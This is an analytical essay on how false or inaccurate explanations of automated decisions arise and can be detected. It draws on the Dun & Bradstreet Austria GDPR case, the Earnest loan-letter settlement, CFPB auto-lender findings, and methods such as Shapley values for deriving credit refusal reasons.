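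Meta's most recent change does little to address this. A June 2026 update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) announced an "About this ad" menu, which brings together labels for AI-generated images and, where available, details of who paid. These tell people how an advert was made and who is behind it, but they still have to use "Why am I seeing this ad?" to learn why it was shown to them.

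Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would also start using people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise adverts. If a conversation about hiking leads to an advert for boots, an explanation that lists only the hiking posts and pages the user looked at will be incomplete.

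## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: a mismatch found through one customer's request

Someone who doubts Facebook's explanation for an advert has little else to go on. But when an automated decision has serious effects, the person affected can make an *explanation request* under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, which requires the organisation responsible to tell her how it reached the decision. An Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, made one after failing a credit check, and the answer seemed to contradict what had happened to her.

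### A refused phone contract

CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment had found that her credit was not good enough. The assessment came from Bisnode Austria, a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The EU's highest court set out these facts in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

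CK first asked D&B about her score. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary by the Frankfurt professors Langenbucher and Bauer, reports that the score she received reflected excellent creditworthiness. D&B also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but declined to give more detail, saying its method was a trade secret.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the GDPR because it had neither given CK enough information nor properly justified withholding it. The court gave D&B two weeks to do one or the other. D&B sent nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused in January 2020, saying that D&B had already told her enough.

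CK appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which thought the city had overstepped its powers by reconsidering a binding ruling it was supposed to enforce. But the 2019 ruling did not specify what D&B had to hand over, so the Vienna court appointed a university professor to work that out. The professor's report arrived in February 2022. Eight days later, the court referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice, which put the case on hold for more than a year while it dealt with a similar dispute about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first ruling.

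### A good score and a refusal

In its order referring the case, the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) wrote, after a simple record check, that the information D&B gave CK was very probably "contrary to the facts". D&B had told her that her credit was very good, but the operator had relied on D&B's rating to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court inferred that the rating D&B disclosed to her was not the one that led to the refusal.

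That is a reasonable inference, but other explanations are possible. As Langenbucher and Bauer point out, there were arguably two automated decisions. D&B calculated a score, and the operator probably compared it with its own minimum score, which was not at issue in the proceedings. D&B's answer could have been true if the operator accepted only the very best scores or applied some further rule. D&B might also have calculated the disclosed score on a different date, from different data. The obvious check was to look at the rating D&B had sent to the operator, but CK apparently still did not have it when the case reached the Court of Justice.

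The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide whether the contradiction existed. It attributed that claim to the Vienna court and discussed the "actual" profiling of CK only "assuming it to be established". Its role was to interpret EU law. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), states that the national court has to settle the dispute.

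The Court distinguished two possible faults. If D&B had only failed to give CK the rating it sent to the operator, she could obtain it through her right to a copy of her own data. If that rating differed from the one D&B had disclosed, D&B also had to explain to her the difference and how it had arrived at the rating the operator used.

"Equal weighting" is also too vague to check. CK cannot learn from it which data D&B used or how D&B turned an address or a date of birth into a number. Two agencies could weight the same data equally and still give her opposite ratings if one treated her district as a good sign and the other as a bad one. The 2019 ruling had already found that D&B's account did not let her understand how D&B had produced the score.

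### The expert's check

According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, its expert thought D&B should disclose four things:

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced her score
- the number it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same number, for example an age band

Anyone who put CK's numbers into the formula would have to get the score D&B had actually given her. That score would also have to explain the conclusion about her credit.

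Reproducing one score would prove little, however, because many formulas give the same result for one person. For example, a hypothetical agency could rate each customer's age, address and sex from 1 to 5 and tell a customer that her score is the average of the three, when it actually uses only the age rating. The explanation would still reproduce her score if her age rating equalled that average.

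| Person | Age | Address | Sex | Score if all three count equally | Score if only age counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Third person | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The customer could do the sum herself, get 3 and conclude that the agency had told her the truth. She would need another person's numbers and actual score to discover that it had not.

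The expert therefore wanted D&B to list all the scores it had calculated with the same formula and supplied in the six months before and the six months after CK's. If there were fewer than 100, D&B would have to extend the period until it had 100. For each score, it would have to state who had commissioned it, when D&B had supplied it and to whom. D&B could then document every case in full or ask the court to pick a smaller number, at least 25. It would have to account for any score that the formula did not reproduce. If the results cast doubt on the formula, an expert would get access to the systems that had calculated the scores.

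This extends a record check to other people's cases. It achieves some of what counterfactual probing does without anyone having to submit an altered application, because the people on the list already differ in age, address and other details. It is also hard to cheat. If the court chooses the cases, D&B cannot pick the ones that fit, and because the list names the recipients, someone could compare D&B's figures with the scores its clients received.

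A wrong formula could still pass this check if it gave nearly the same scores as the real one, and the check would not show how the phone operator used the result. It also requires the credit details of at least 25 other people, who have privacy rights of their own, and the expert did not want those details anonymised.

### The judgment of February 2025

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union later held that it does contain "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court read to mean an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An agency has therefore not answered her request if it describes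 only credit scoring in general, or a method it did not use in her case.

She must also be able to understand the answer. The Court ruled that an organisation cannot satisfy the duty merely by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. For instance, a credit agency could tell a customer that she would have reached the required score after two more years at the same address.

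A what-if explanation of this kind is easy to follow, but Langenbucher and Bauer object that the agency can choose which one to give. Only someone with access to the model can generate these explanations, and the agency has an interest in looking good. Suppose a customer would have got her contract if she had either had one fewer credit card or lived in the next district. If the agency mentions only the credit card, its explanation is true but omits that her address also counted against her, and she cannot discover this. Langenbucher and Bauer would give a neutral body, probably a public one, access to the model so that it could produce standardised explanations. They also regret that customers cannot get the formula under the ruling, because a specialist acting for a customer could have analysed it.

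The Vienna court had asked whether a person must receive enough information to tell if the explanation is true. Without that, it argued, the right would be meaningless, because any firm could give a false answer without being caught. Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice, agreed. In his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), he wrote that the information must let the customer check "whether it corresponds to the facts", and that she should be able to verify a causal link between the criteria and the result. But he thought firms did not have to disclose their algorithms, since most people could not understand them.

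The Court required the explanation to describe what actually happened, but did not repeat his words about checking. It noted that a different part of Article 15 lets people check the accuracy of their own data. A false explanation therefore breaches the GDPR, but the judgment does not expressly entitle customers to what they would need to expose it. In practice, an explanation short enough for a customer to understand will also usually contain too little detail to test. A formula can be tested, but is not by itself an explanation.

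The ruling on trade secrets may offer a way around this. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance. If a firm believes the information it owes a customer contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

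A court could use this procedure to run the expert's check in private and tell CK only the result. But the procedure covers information that the firm would otherwise owe the customer, and the judgment does not make clear whether this includes the full formula or the comparison scores. Richard de la Tour accepted more explicitly that someone might need further information to verify an explanation, and that a court should then weigh the competing rights. He did not think CK was entitled to other people's personal data, but he suggested that anonymised examples might help her understand the decision.

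### After the judgment

The Vienna court does not appear to have published a further ruling in CK's case, so it is still not publicly known whether D&B gave her a false score or whether the court ordered the comparison its expert had proposed.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the trade association that represents credit agencies. The authority warned that general descriptions would probably not be enough and that agencies had to address the individual case.

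In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) decided another dispute about a credit agency. According to the court's earlier record, it had paused the case to wait for the ruling on CK's questions. The agency was probably the same one, since it had merged with another company on the same day as Bisnode did. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency had told the complainant that it did not make automated decisions and held no specific scoring data about them. During the proceedings it emerged that the agency had given companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018. One was 2.02, and another was a 2 on a traffic-light scale, indicating "very good creditworthiness".

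This mismatch is better established than CK's because the agency's own records contradicted what it had said. Its denial of automated decision-making may have been an honest legal position. Until the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA in December 2023, an agency could argue that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. The ruling ended that argument for cases in which the client relies heavily on the score. But whether the agency had any scores on file was a factual question, which it could have answered by checking its records. The court gave it four weeks to supply a proper explanation. It also rejected the agency's trade secrecy claim because, despite repeated requests, the agency had not identified the secrets or submitted them for review.

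The second case also weakens the inference in the first, because it shows that the agency did send very good scores to its clients. The very good score in CK's disclosure is therefore suspicious only because of the refusal that followed.

A more recent ruling has narrowed the right to an explanation. On 7 April 2021 a man asked a credit agency for his data. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score two years earlier, as it might do before letting a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The Federal Administrative Court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because such scores were a decisive factor for the agency's clients. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set that judgment aside on 11 June 2026. It held that the right applies only if a decision was actually made that relied on the score and significantly affected the person.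 The lower court had not established that the company had made such a decision about him.

A person may have to know about a decision before she can find out how a score contributed to it. CK knew because the operator had told her why it refused. If an online shop stops offering a customer payment by invoice, she may never suspect that a score was involved. People who get what they want have no claim under this ruling, so requests like CK's are unlikely to reveal false explanations of good scores.

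### Why nobody noticed before

A credit agency can give customers false explanations for years without any visible fault in its service, because it still calculates scores and its clients still use them. Several reasons could explain why a mismatch goes unnoticed until a customer asks, and the Austrian cases support some better than others.

No one involved had all the facts. The phone operator knew the rating it had received and that it had refused CK, but had no reason to see what D&B later told her. D&B knew what it had told CK and what it had sent to the operator, but may not have known about the refusal. Only CK had both the refusal and D&B's answer, and she had the answer only because she asked for it. The scores in the second case also came out only because the complainant went to court.

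Even without a request, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to give meaningful information about its logic. But a firm can ignore these duties too without anyone noticing. In September 2025 the campaign group noyb (2025) published a decision by the Austrian authority against a firm that had calculated a score called RiskIndicator and passed it on. The firm had not told the complainant that automated decision-making was taking place or how it worked, and the authority found this breach because of the complaint. An energy supplier in the same case had given no information even when asked.

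Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also relies on the person affected to ask for an explanation. They can ask what part an AI system played in certain decisions, if the Act classes the system as high-risk and the decision seriously affects them. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 86 may have little practical effect before then.

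Asking for an explanation is slow and often fruitless. The judgment gives no figures on how many refused customers ask for one, but CK's experience suggests why many would give up. She spent more than five years in litigation after winning her first ruling, and the contract was worth €10 a month. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, it was already normal in 2022 for firms to cite trade secrets and leave such requests unanswered or barely answer them. This is the court's impression, and courts mostly see the requests that went badly. The 2025 judgment has made outright refusal harder to defend, but it has less effect on a firm that sends a short, confident and false answer, because the customer may accept it.

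A false explanation can go unnoticed if it is plausible. D&B's answer raised suspicion because it was so hard to reconcile with the refusal. If D&B had invented a poor score, the answer would have been just as false, but it would have agreed with everything CK knew. She might have complained that it was too vague, but she would have had no particular reason to think it untrue. TikTok's explanations probably escaped notice because they were plausible too.

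People can miss even a glaring contradiction if they aren't looking for one. The City of Vienna found D&B's answer sufficient. The 2019 ruling, as the later judgments describe it, criticised the answer as incomplete. Both decisions were about whether D&B had said enough. The Vienna court also compared the answer with what had happened to CK, which required neither technical knowledge nor D&B's code.

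**Firms have little reason to test their explanations.** If D&B's scores were poor predictors, its clients would lose money on customers who did not pay, and would complain or go to a competitor. But a false explanation sent to a customer costs the client nothing. Credit agencies therefore probably monitor the accuracy of their scores much more closely than the accuracy of their explanations. The court documents do not show what D&B monitored, so this is an inference from incentives. The second case fits it, though, because whoever told the complainant that no scoring data existed had either not checked the agency's records or ignored them. Langenbucher and Bauer also see a conflict of interest in how firms explain their scores, because a more candid explanation could reveal flaws in the model or expose the firm to a lawsuit.

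### What one answer can show

CK's request produced one answer about one person. If that answer was false, an employee might have copied the wrong figure, the software that answered requests might have used a different formula from the one used to score customers, or D&B might have misled everyone who asked. These faults call for different remedies, but they would look the same to CK.

The second case does not establish a pattern either, because the faults were different. The agency gave CK a questionable score but told the other complainant that it had no score. Both cases also reached the courts only because someone asked, doubted the reply and persisted. The record leaves out people who believed a false answer or accepted a true one, so nobody can estimate from such cases how often credit agencies give false explanations. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar weakness, because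 its enforcement has relied on complaints.

The court would have learned more from the expert's list of 100 scores. If the stated formula had reproduced every score except CK's, the likely explanation would have been a mistake in her case. If it had failed to reproduce scores throughout the list, the formula would have been false, and the agency would have had to explain how it really scored people. A data protection authority can make this comparison without a court case, because the GDPR lets it obtain from a firm all the information it needs for its work. It could also ask for the explanations the firm had sent to other customers, which the expert's list would not have included.

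Campaigners could collect explanations from many customers of one agency, but only from people who had asked for one and whose scores had led to a significant decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must either send the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. When a lender sends the reasons without being asked, an investigator can compare them with the lender's file even if the applicant never doubted them.

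## Earnest: wrong reasons in loan refusal letters

CK had to ask for an explanation and then fight for it in court. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a loan to send the applicant a letter, called an *adverse action notice*, that gives the reasons or offers them on request. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General, including that some of its letters gave the wrong reasons. Earnest denied the allegations.

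### What the letter must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons for a refusal must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply tell the applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

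The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system to refuse the application, the reasons must come from the factors in that system. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it might puzzle her. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

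The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample form with 23 reasons to tick, such as "Length of employment" and "Bankruptcy", and a space for others. None of the 23 concerns education. The notes tell lenders to add any missing reasons they commonly use, and warn that ticking the closest listed reason does not satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks can't give "insufficient credit references" as its reason.

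The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this to AI. If a model refused someone because of her profession, a letter citing insufficient income would probably break the law, even if the lender saw her profession as a guide to future earnings. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal had little effect on the duty, because the warning about the closest factor is in the regulation's appendix.

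*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) links the need for accuracy to the Act's ban on discrimination. If any plausible reason were acceptable, a lender could refuse someone because of her race and blame her income.

### The allegations

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists several complaints besides the one about the letters, including that Earnest's scoring had discriminatory effects and that one of its rules automatically refused some non-citizens. The two sides settled through an assurance of discontinuance, a set of promises filed in court in place of a lawsuit, so no judge ruled on the allegations.

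According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education. Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the *cohort default rate* of the applicant's college, a US Department of Education figure for how often loans associated with that college go into default. The figure describes a group of borrowers, so an applicant could lose points for it even if she had never missed a payment.

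Employees who refused an application by hand had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu in Earnest's database. Some versions of the menu did not include all the educational factors that the models used, which were the college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. Many other reasons were also missing at various times. If the true reason was not on the menu, the employee picked a different one from the menu.

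Earnest also introduced software to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes the software failed to produce a specific reason, and the application went to an employee. The employee had to work out why the model had refused it without being able to see how the model had reached that result.

### How a false letter arises

Suppose a teacher applied to refinance her student loans in 2016. The scorecard below is also invented, but it includes two of the educational factors named in the allegations. Each factor on the scorecard is worth up to 20 points, and an applicant needs 70 to pass.

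| Factor | The teacher's points | Average for applicants who just passed | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 17 | 18 | Yes |
| Payment history | 20 | 19 | Yes |
| Savings | 13 | 14 | Yes |
| Type of degree | 9 | 9 | No |
| College's default rate | 2 | 12 | No |
| Total | 61 | 72 | |

One method the CFPB accepts for choosing reasons is to find where an applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The teacher scored 10 points below that average on her college's default rate, and at most one point below it on anything else. If she had scored the average on her college's default rate, she would have had 71 points and got the loan.

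The employee who handles her refusal may be able to see all this, but he has to choose a reason from a menu that offers only income, payment history and savings. A teacher's salary is modest, so he picks "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This is false, because even full marks for income would have left her with only 64 points.

Nobody set out to mislead the applicant. An analyst added a factor to the model, a programmer built a menu of reasons that didn't include it, and an employee chose the nearest reason so that the letter could go out. The employee knew the reason was not quite right, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest knew or should have known that its practices were unfair or deceptive. Still, a more careful employee would have had to choose from the same menu.

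The letter could also go wrong if software chose the reasons. Suppose the software produces none for the teacher, so an employee has to write them. He receives her file and her total of 61, but not the points for each factor. He looks for a weakness, notices her salary and writes that her income was insufficient, which he believes. Adding the college's default rate to the menu would not have prevented this letter, because he had no way of knowing that the rate was the reason.

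### Comparing the menu with the model's inputs

Earnest could have found the gaps in its menu before sending any letters by comparing the factors that can lower an applicant's score with the reasons available for letters. Every factor needs a reason that describes it. In the teacher's case, type of degree and the college's default rate have none, so anyone the model refuses mainly for either of them will get a letter that gives the wrong reason.

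A stated reason that only loosely matches the actual one should count as a gap. If the menu had offered "education", the teacher would probably have taken it to mean her own qualifications rather than other people's unpaid loans. The CFPB's distinction between bank references and credit references suggests that a lender has to be at least that precise.

It also helps to look for reasons that match no factor in the model. If a model does not use length of employment, the lender is wrong to give that as the reason for any of the model's refusals. The reason may still belong on the menu if staff refuse some applicants on their own judgment, but the software should then offer it only for those refusals.

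A lender has to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the menu changes. Earnest used different models at different times, and its menu went through several versions. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met Earnest's fair lending policy, but according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received a written certification. The fair lending policy was about discrimination, but the certification could also have included a check that the menu had a reason matching the new criterion.

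Even with a complete menu, an employee can choose the wrong reason or have to guess. A lender could measure how often staff have to guess by counting the refusals for which its software produces no reason. It could then give staff past refusals whose causes it knows, with the same limited information they normally have, and see how often they identify the right cause.

### What applicants could not see

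The teacher has almost no chance of discovering the error. She knows her income is modest, so the letter agrees with her own records. She has never seen the pass mark, her points or the list of factors. The letter does not have to say how her income counted, so it gives her no figure to check. A colleague with the same salary and a degree from another college might have got the loan, but they would have to compare their applications to find out, and even then they might not think of the colleges.

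She can't change where she studied, but with an accurate letter she would have known to look for a lender that ignores it. Instead she may wait for a pay rise and apply to Earnest again.

The Attorney General alleged that the college default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. If refusal letters had named that factor, applicants or their advisers might have challenged it sooner. Giving other reasons made a challenge less likely, whether or not anyone at Earnest intended that.

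Investigators could see evidence that applicants could not. The assurance describes the entries missing from the menu, the models' inputs, Earnest's written policies and its internal messages. In some messages, employees discussed the biases of individual underwriters (the staff who assess applications) or worried that underwriters were misapplying risk adjustments. Those messages concern lending decisions, though, and the allegations about letters seem to rest mainly on the menu, the inputs and the way staff worked.

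The assurance gives no count of false letters and does not describe anyone checking individual letters against applicants' files, so it is much better evidence of how wrong reasons could arise than of how common they were. Earnest's denial covers these allegations too, but which reasons a menu contained on a given date is a matter of record, so Earnest could have rebutted a mistake about that fairly easily. It is also unclear from the assurance what prompted the investigation, or whether any applicant had complained about a letter.

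### What the settlement requires

The settlement requires Earnest to keep records and run tests, but only some of them would help to detect a false reason.

| Requirement | Could it reveal a wrong reason? |
|---|---|
| Methods to confirm the accuracy of the system that supplies reasons, and to validate each reason on every letter | Yes, directly |
| Data on each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it and the outcome | Yes, if someone compares the data with the letter |
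| Yearly inventory of models, including their parameters and dates of use | Yes, if someone compares it with the menu for the same dates |
| Inventory of automatic refusal rules, including the features, thresholds and dates | Yes, for refusals under those rules |
| Documentation of staff decisions, for at least four years | Only if it shows why the employee refused |
| Yearly fair lending tests of models and automatic refusal rules | No, these address unequal outcomes |
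| Yearly assessment of staff decisions under fair lending and consumer protection law | Only if the assessors also read the letters |
| Repayment history of approved loans | No, this shows how well the model predicts default |

The assurance lets Earnest decide how to validate the reasons. With a scorecard like the teacher's, a reviewer could recalculate her points and see that income was not the problem. A more complex model would need a separate method to work out which factors counted most. Earnest must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, which should make it less likely that an employee has to guess.

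The required records have a gap. The list of data Earnest must keep for each application does not mention the reasons Earnest gave, and the inventories do not mention old versions of the menu. Earnest could hardly validate every letter without keeping the reasons, but an investigator who wanted to know why a letter from three years earlier was wrong would also need the old menu.

Fair lending tests cannot fill that gap, because letters can give false reasons even when refusal rates are equal across groups.

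The settlement bans Earnest from using a college's default rate or rank in its models. Both are factors in the allegations about the menu. The ban does not cover type of degree, another of those factors. If Earnest still scores degree type, the menu needs an entry for it.

Earnest has up to 330 days after the filing to review its compliance, correct any faults and send the Attorney General its first report, followed by annual reports for three years. The assurance does not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders may never learn whether the letters became accurate. It also does not require Earnest to send corrected letters to people it had already refused. The Attorney General may use the $2.5 million for payments to consumers, but does not have to.

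Federal law on unequal outcomes has since changed. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule effective from 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a policy harms a protected group more than others without good business justification, even if the lender did not intend it. None of the three changes Cooley lists affects the duty to give accurate reasons. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Whatever the outcome of the lawsuit, Earnest must keep running its fair lending tests unless the parties or a court amend the assurance.

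## US auto lenders: checking the reasons drawn from a credit model

Earnest's staff allegedly gave wrong reasons because the menu of reasons they chose from did not match the model. A lender can avoid this by having software work out the reasons from the model, but someone still has to check that the software gets them right. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that some auto lenders had not checked.

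### What the examiners found

The CFPB sends examiners into the lenders it supervises, so it does not have to wait for a customer to question a letter. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), some of the car-loan companies it had recently examined used machine-learning models with more than a thousand input variables. Many of these were "alternative data", information that lenders have not traditionally used for credit scoring. The companies kept a variable if their analysis suggested that it improved accuracy at all, and they did not require the improvement to be measured.

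Examiners found that the companies had not done enough to ensure they selected the right reasons for refusals based on a model's score, and had not validated that their selection process gave accurate results. The examiners told them to test the process. The companies then rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

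The CFPB does not name the companies or say how many there were, and it generally uses the plural even when a finding may concern only one. It says the companies lacked good evidence that their letters were right, but does not say that any letter was wrong. In credit-card examinations covered by the same publication, CFPB staff produced alternative versions of the lenders' models and compared how well they predicted. With similar access, examiners could probably have rerun individual car-loan refusals, but the publication does not mention anyone doing so.

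### From a score to a reason code

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a method they developed at the bank Wells Fargo for deriving reasons from a model. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference, usually a real or averaged applicant whose loan the lender would approve. It divides the difference between their scores among the variables, and each variable's share is its contribution. A lender can then rank the contributions and look up a standard phrase, or reason code, for each of the top few. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

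The division is easy if the model is a simple scorecard that assigns points for each variable separately. A variable's contribution is the reference's points for it minus the applicant's.

A lender whose model has a thousand variables also has to group them. If 30 variables each measure some aspect of credit history, each could rank too low to appear in the letter, even though together they counted against the applicant more than anything else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes treating several measures of credit history as a single factor that a lender can explain to an applicant.

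### Choosing the reference

A hypothetical applicant for a car loan scores 565 points, 35 below the lender's cut-off of 600. He uses most of his credit-card limit and has a short credit history, but is otherwise typical.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for card use | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| Points for length of credit history | 25 | 55 | 75 |
| Points for everything else | 520 | 520 | 520 |
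| Total | 565 | 635 | 660 |

Compared with the average applicant, he loses 40 points for card use and 30 for his short history, so card use is the top reason. Compared with the average approved applicant, he loses 45 points for card use and 50 for his short history, so the short history is the top reason. Both calculations are correct. The order changes because approved applicants at this lender have much longer histories than applicants in general, but use their cards only slightly less.

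A letter has room for both reasons, so their order would hardly matter here. The order matters when the choice of reference determines which factors make the top four. Under CFPB commentary, a lender can use as its reference either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method must give substantially similar results to one of these. The average of approved applicants is a different reference from both, because the approved group includes people who passed easily.

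*Navigating Disagreement* favours a reference close to the pass mark. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application, and a comparison with someone who barely passed best shows where the applicant fell short. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but note that this reference would vary by customer and be harder to explain. Their illustration instead uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each variable.

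The top reason given for a refusal can change with the comparison group, even when everyone in each group only narrowly passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained a model on simulated credit records, with a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals twice, each time comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They picked the 50 at random for one explanation, and picked the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant for the other. The top reason differed for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the model had much less effect, since the top reason changed for only about 7% when they replaced the model with the simulation's true risk formula and kept the same random comparison groups.

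Sudjianto and Burakov chose an extreme case in which a refused applicant had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit on credit cards and similar accounts. They compared the same applicant with two groups, using the same model, and measured how much late payments and card use each contributed to the log odds of default. An increase of 0.7 in log odds roughly doubles the odds. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87, while card use contributed −0.07 because that group's average card use was also 53%. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, late payments contributed 0.61 and card use 1.14.

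A lender therefore needs to choose its reference before looking at the reasons, and record the choice. Otherwise it could try several references and send whichever reason was least embarrassing, much as Langenbucher and Bauer feared credit agencies would do with what-if explanations.

### Shapley values

Dividing the difference in scores among variables is harder when one variable's effect depends on another. Suppose a model takes off 25 points for high card use alone and 15 for a short credit history alone, but 70 for both together. Thirty of those points come from the combination, so the software needs a rule for dividing them between the two variables.

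Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the 70 points between the variables by averaging over the orders in which the variables can change. Starting from the reference, the software switches the variables to the applicant's values one at a time. If card use changes first, it takes off 25 points. If it changes second, after credit history has taken off 15, it takes off the remaining 55. Its average is 40. Credit history takes off 15 points if it changes first and 45 if it changes second, an average of 30. The two contributions add up to the full difference of 70.

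For *n* variables, the contribution of variable *k* is

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of variables that does not include *k*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in the set. To find v(S), the software builds a mixed record that takes the variables in *S* from the applicant and the rest from the reference, then subtracts the mixed record's score from the reference's score. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in *S* change before *k*. The second bracket is the extra points lost when *k* changes too. Nair and colleagues use this version, called baseline Shapley, because it only requires running the model on mixed records.

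Six variables require 64 runs for each reference, but a thousand would require 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits. Lenders with large models therefore have to group variables, approximate the Shapley values or use a model with a simpler structure. If variables interact only in pairs, Nair and colleagues' method needs four calculations per pair, or about two million for a thousand variables. Lenders that group variables have to do so before the calculation. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values.

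### Resetting one variable at a time

A simple form of counterfactual probing is to reset one of the applicant's variables to the reference value and check whether the decision changes. On the invented scorecard, resetting card use to the average applicant's value raises the score to 605, which reverses the refusal. Resetting credit history raises it to only 595, which does not. With the average approved applicant's values, resetting card use gives 610 and resetting credit history gives 615, so either change reverses the refusal. Whether short history passes the test therefore depends on the reference used.

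On a scorecard, a variable's contribution equals the points recovered by resetting it to its reference value. In a model with interactions, the two numbers can differ. The three models below all give the applicant 565 points and the reference 635, with the same Shapley values of 40 for card use and 30 for short history.

| How the model treats the two problems | Cost of high card use alone | Cost of short history alone | Score after resetting card use | Score after resetting history |
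|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 40 | 30 | 605, approve | 595, refuse |
| Extra penalty for having both | 25 | 15 | 620, approve | 610, approve |
| Overlapping penalties | 60 | 50 | 585, refuse | 575, refuse |

In the last model, resetting either variable alone does not reverse the refusal, because most of the penalty remains while the other is unchanged. A tester who reset the variables only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither reason was true. Resetting both together avoids this mistake.

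*Navigating Disagreement* gives an example in which Shapley values are a less helpful guide than resetting one factor at a time. A short history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between short history and card use, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting card use alone would remove the full 4. If the lender had the wrong card balance for the applicant, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. The paper does not conclude that lenders should rank reasons by single resets instead, because these fail when penalties overlap.

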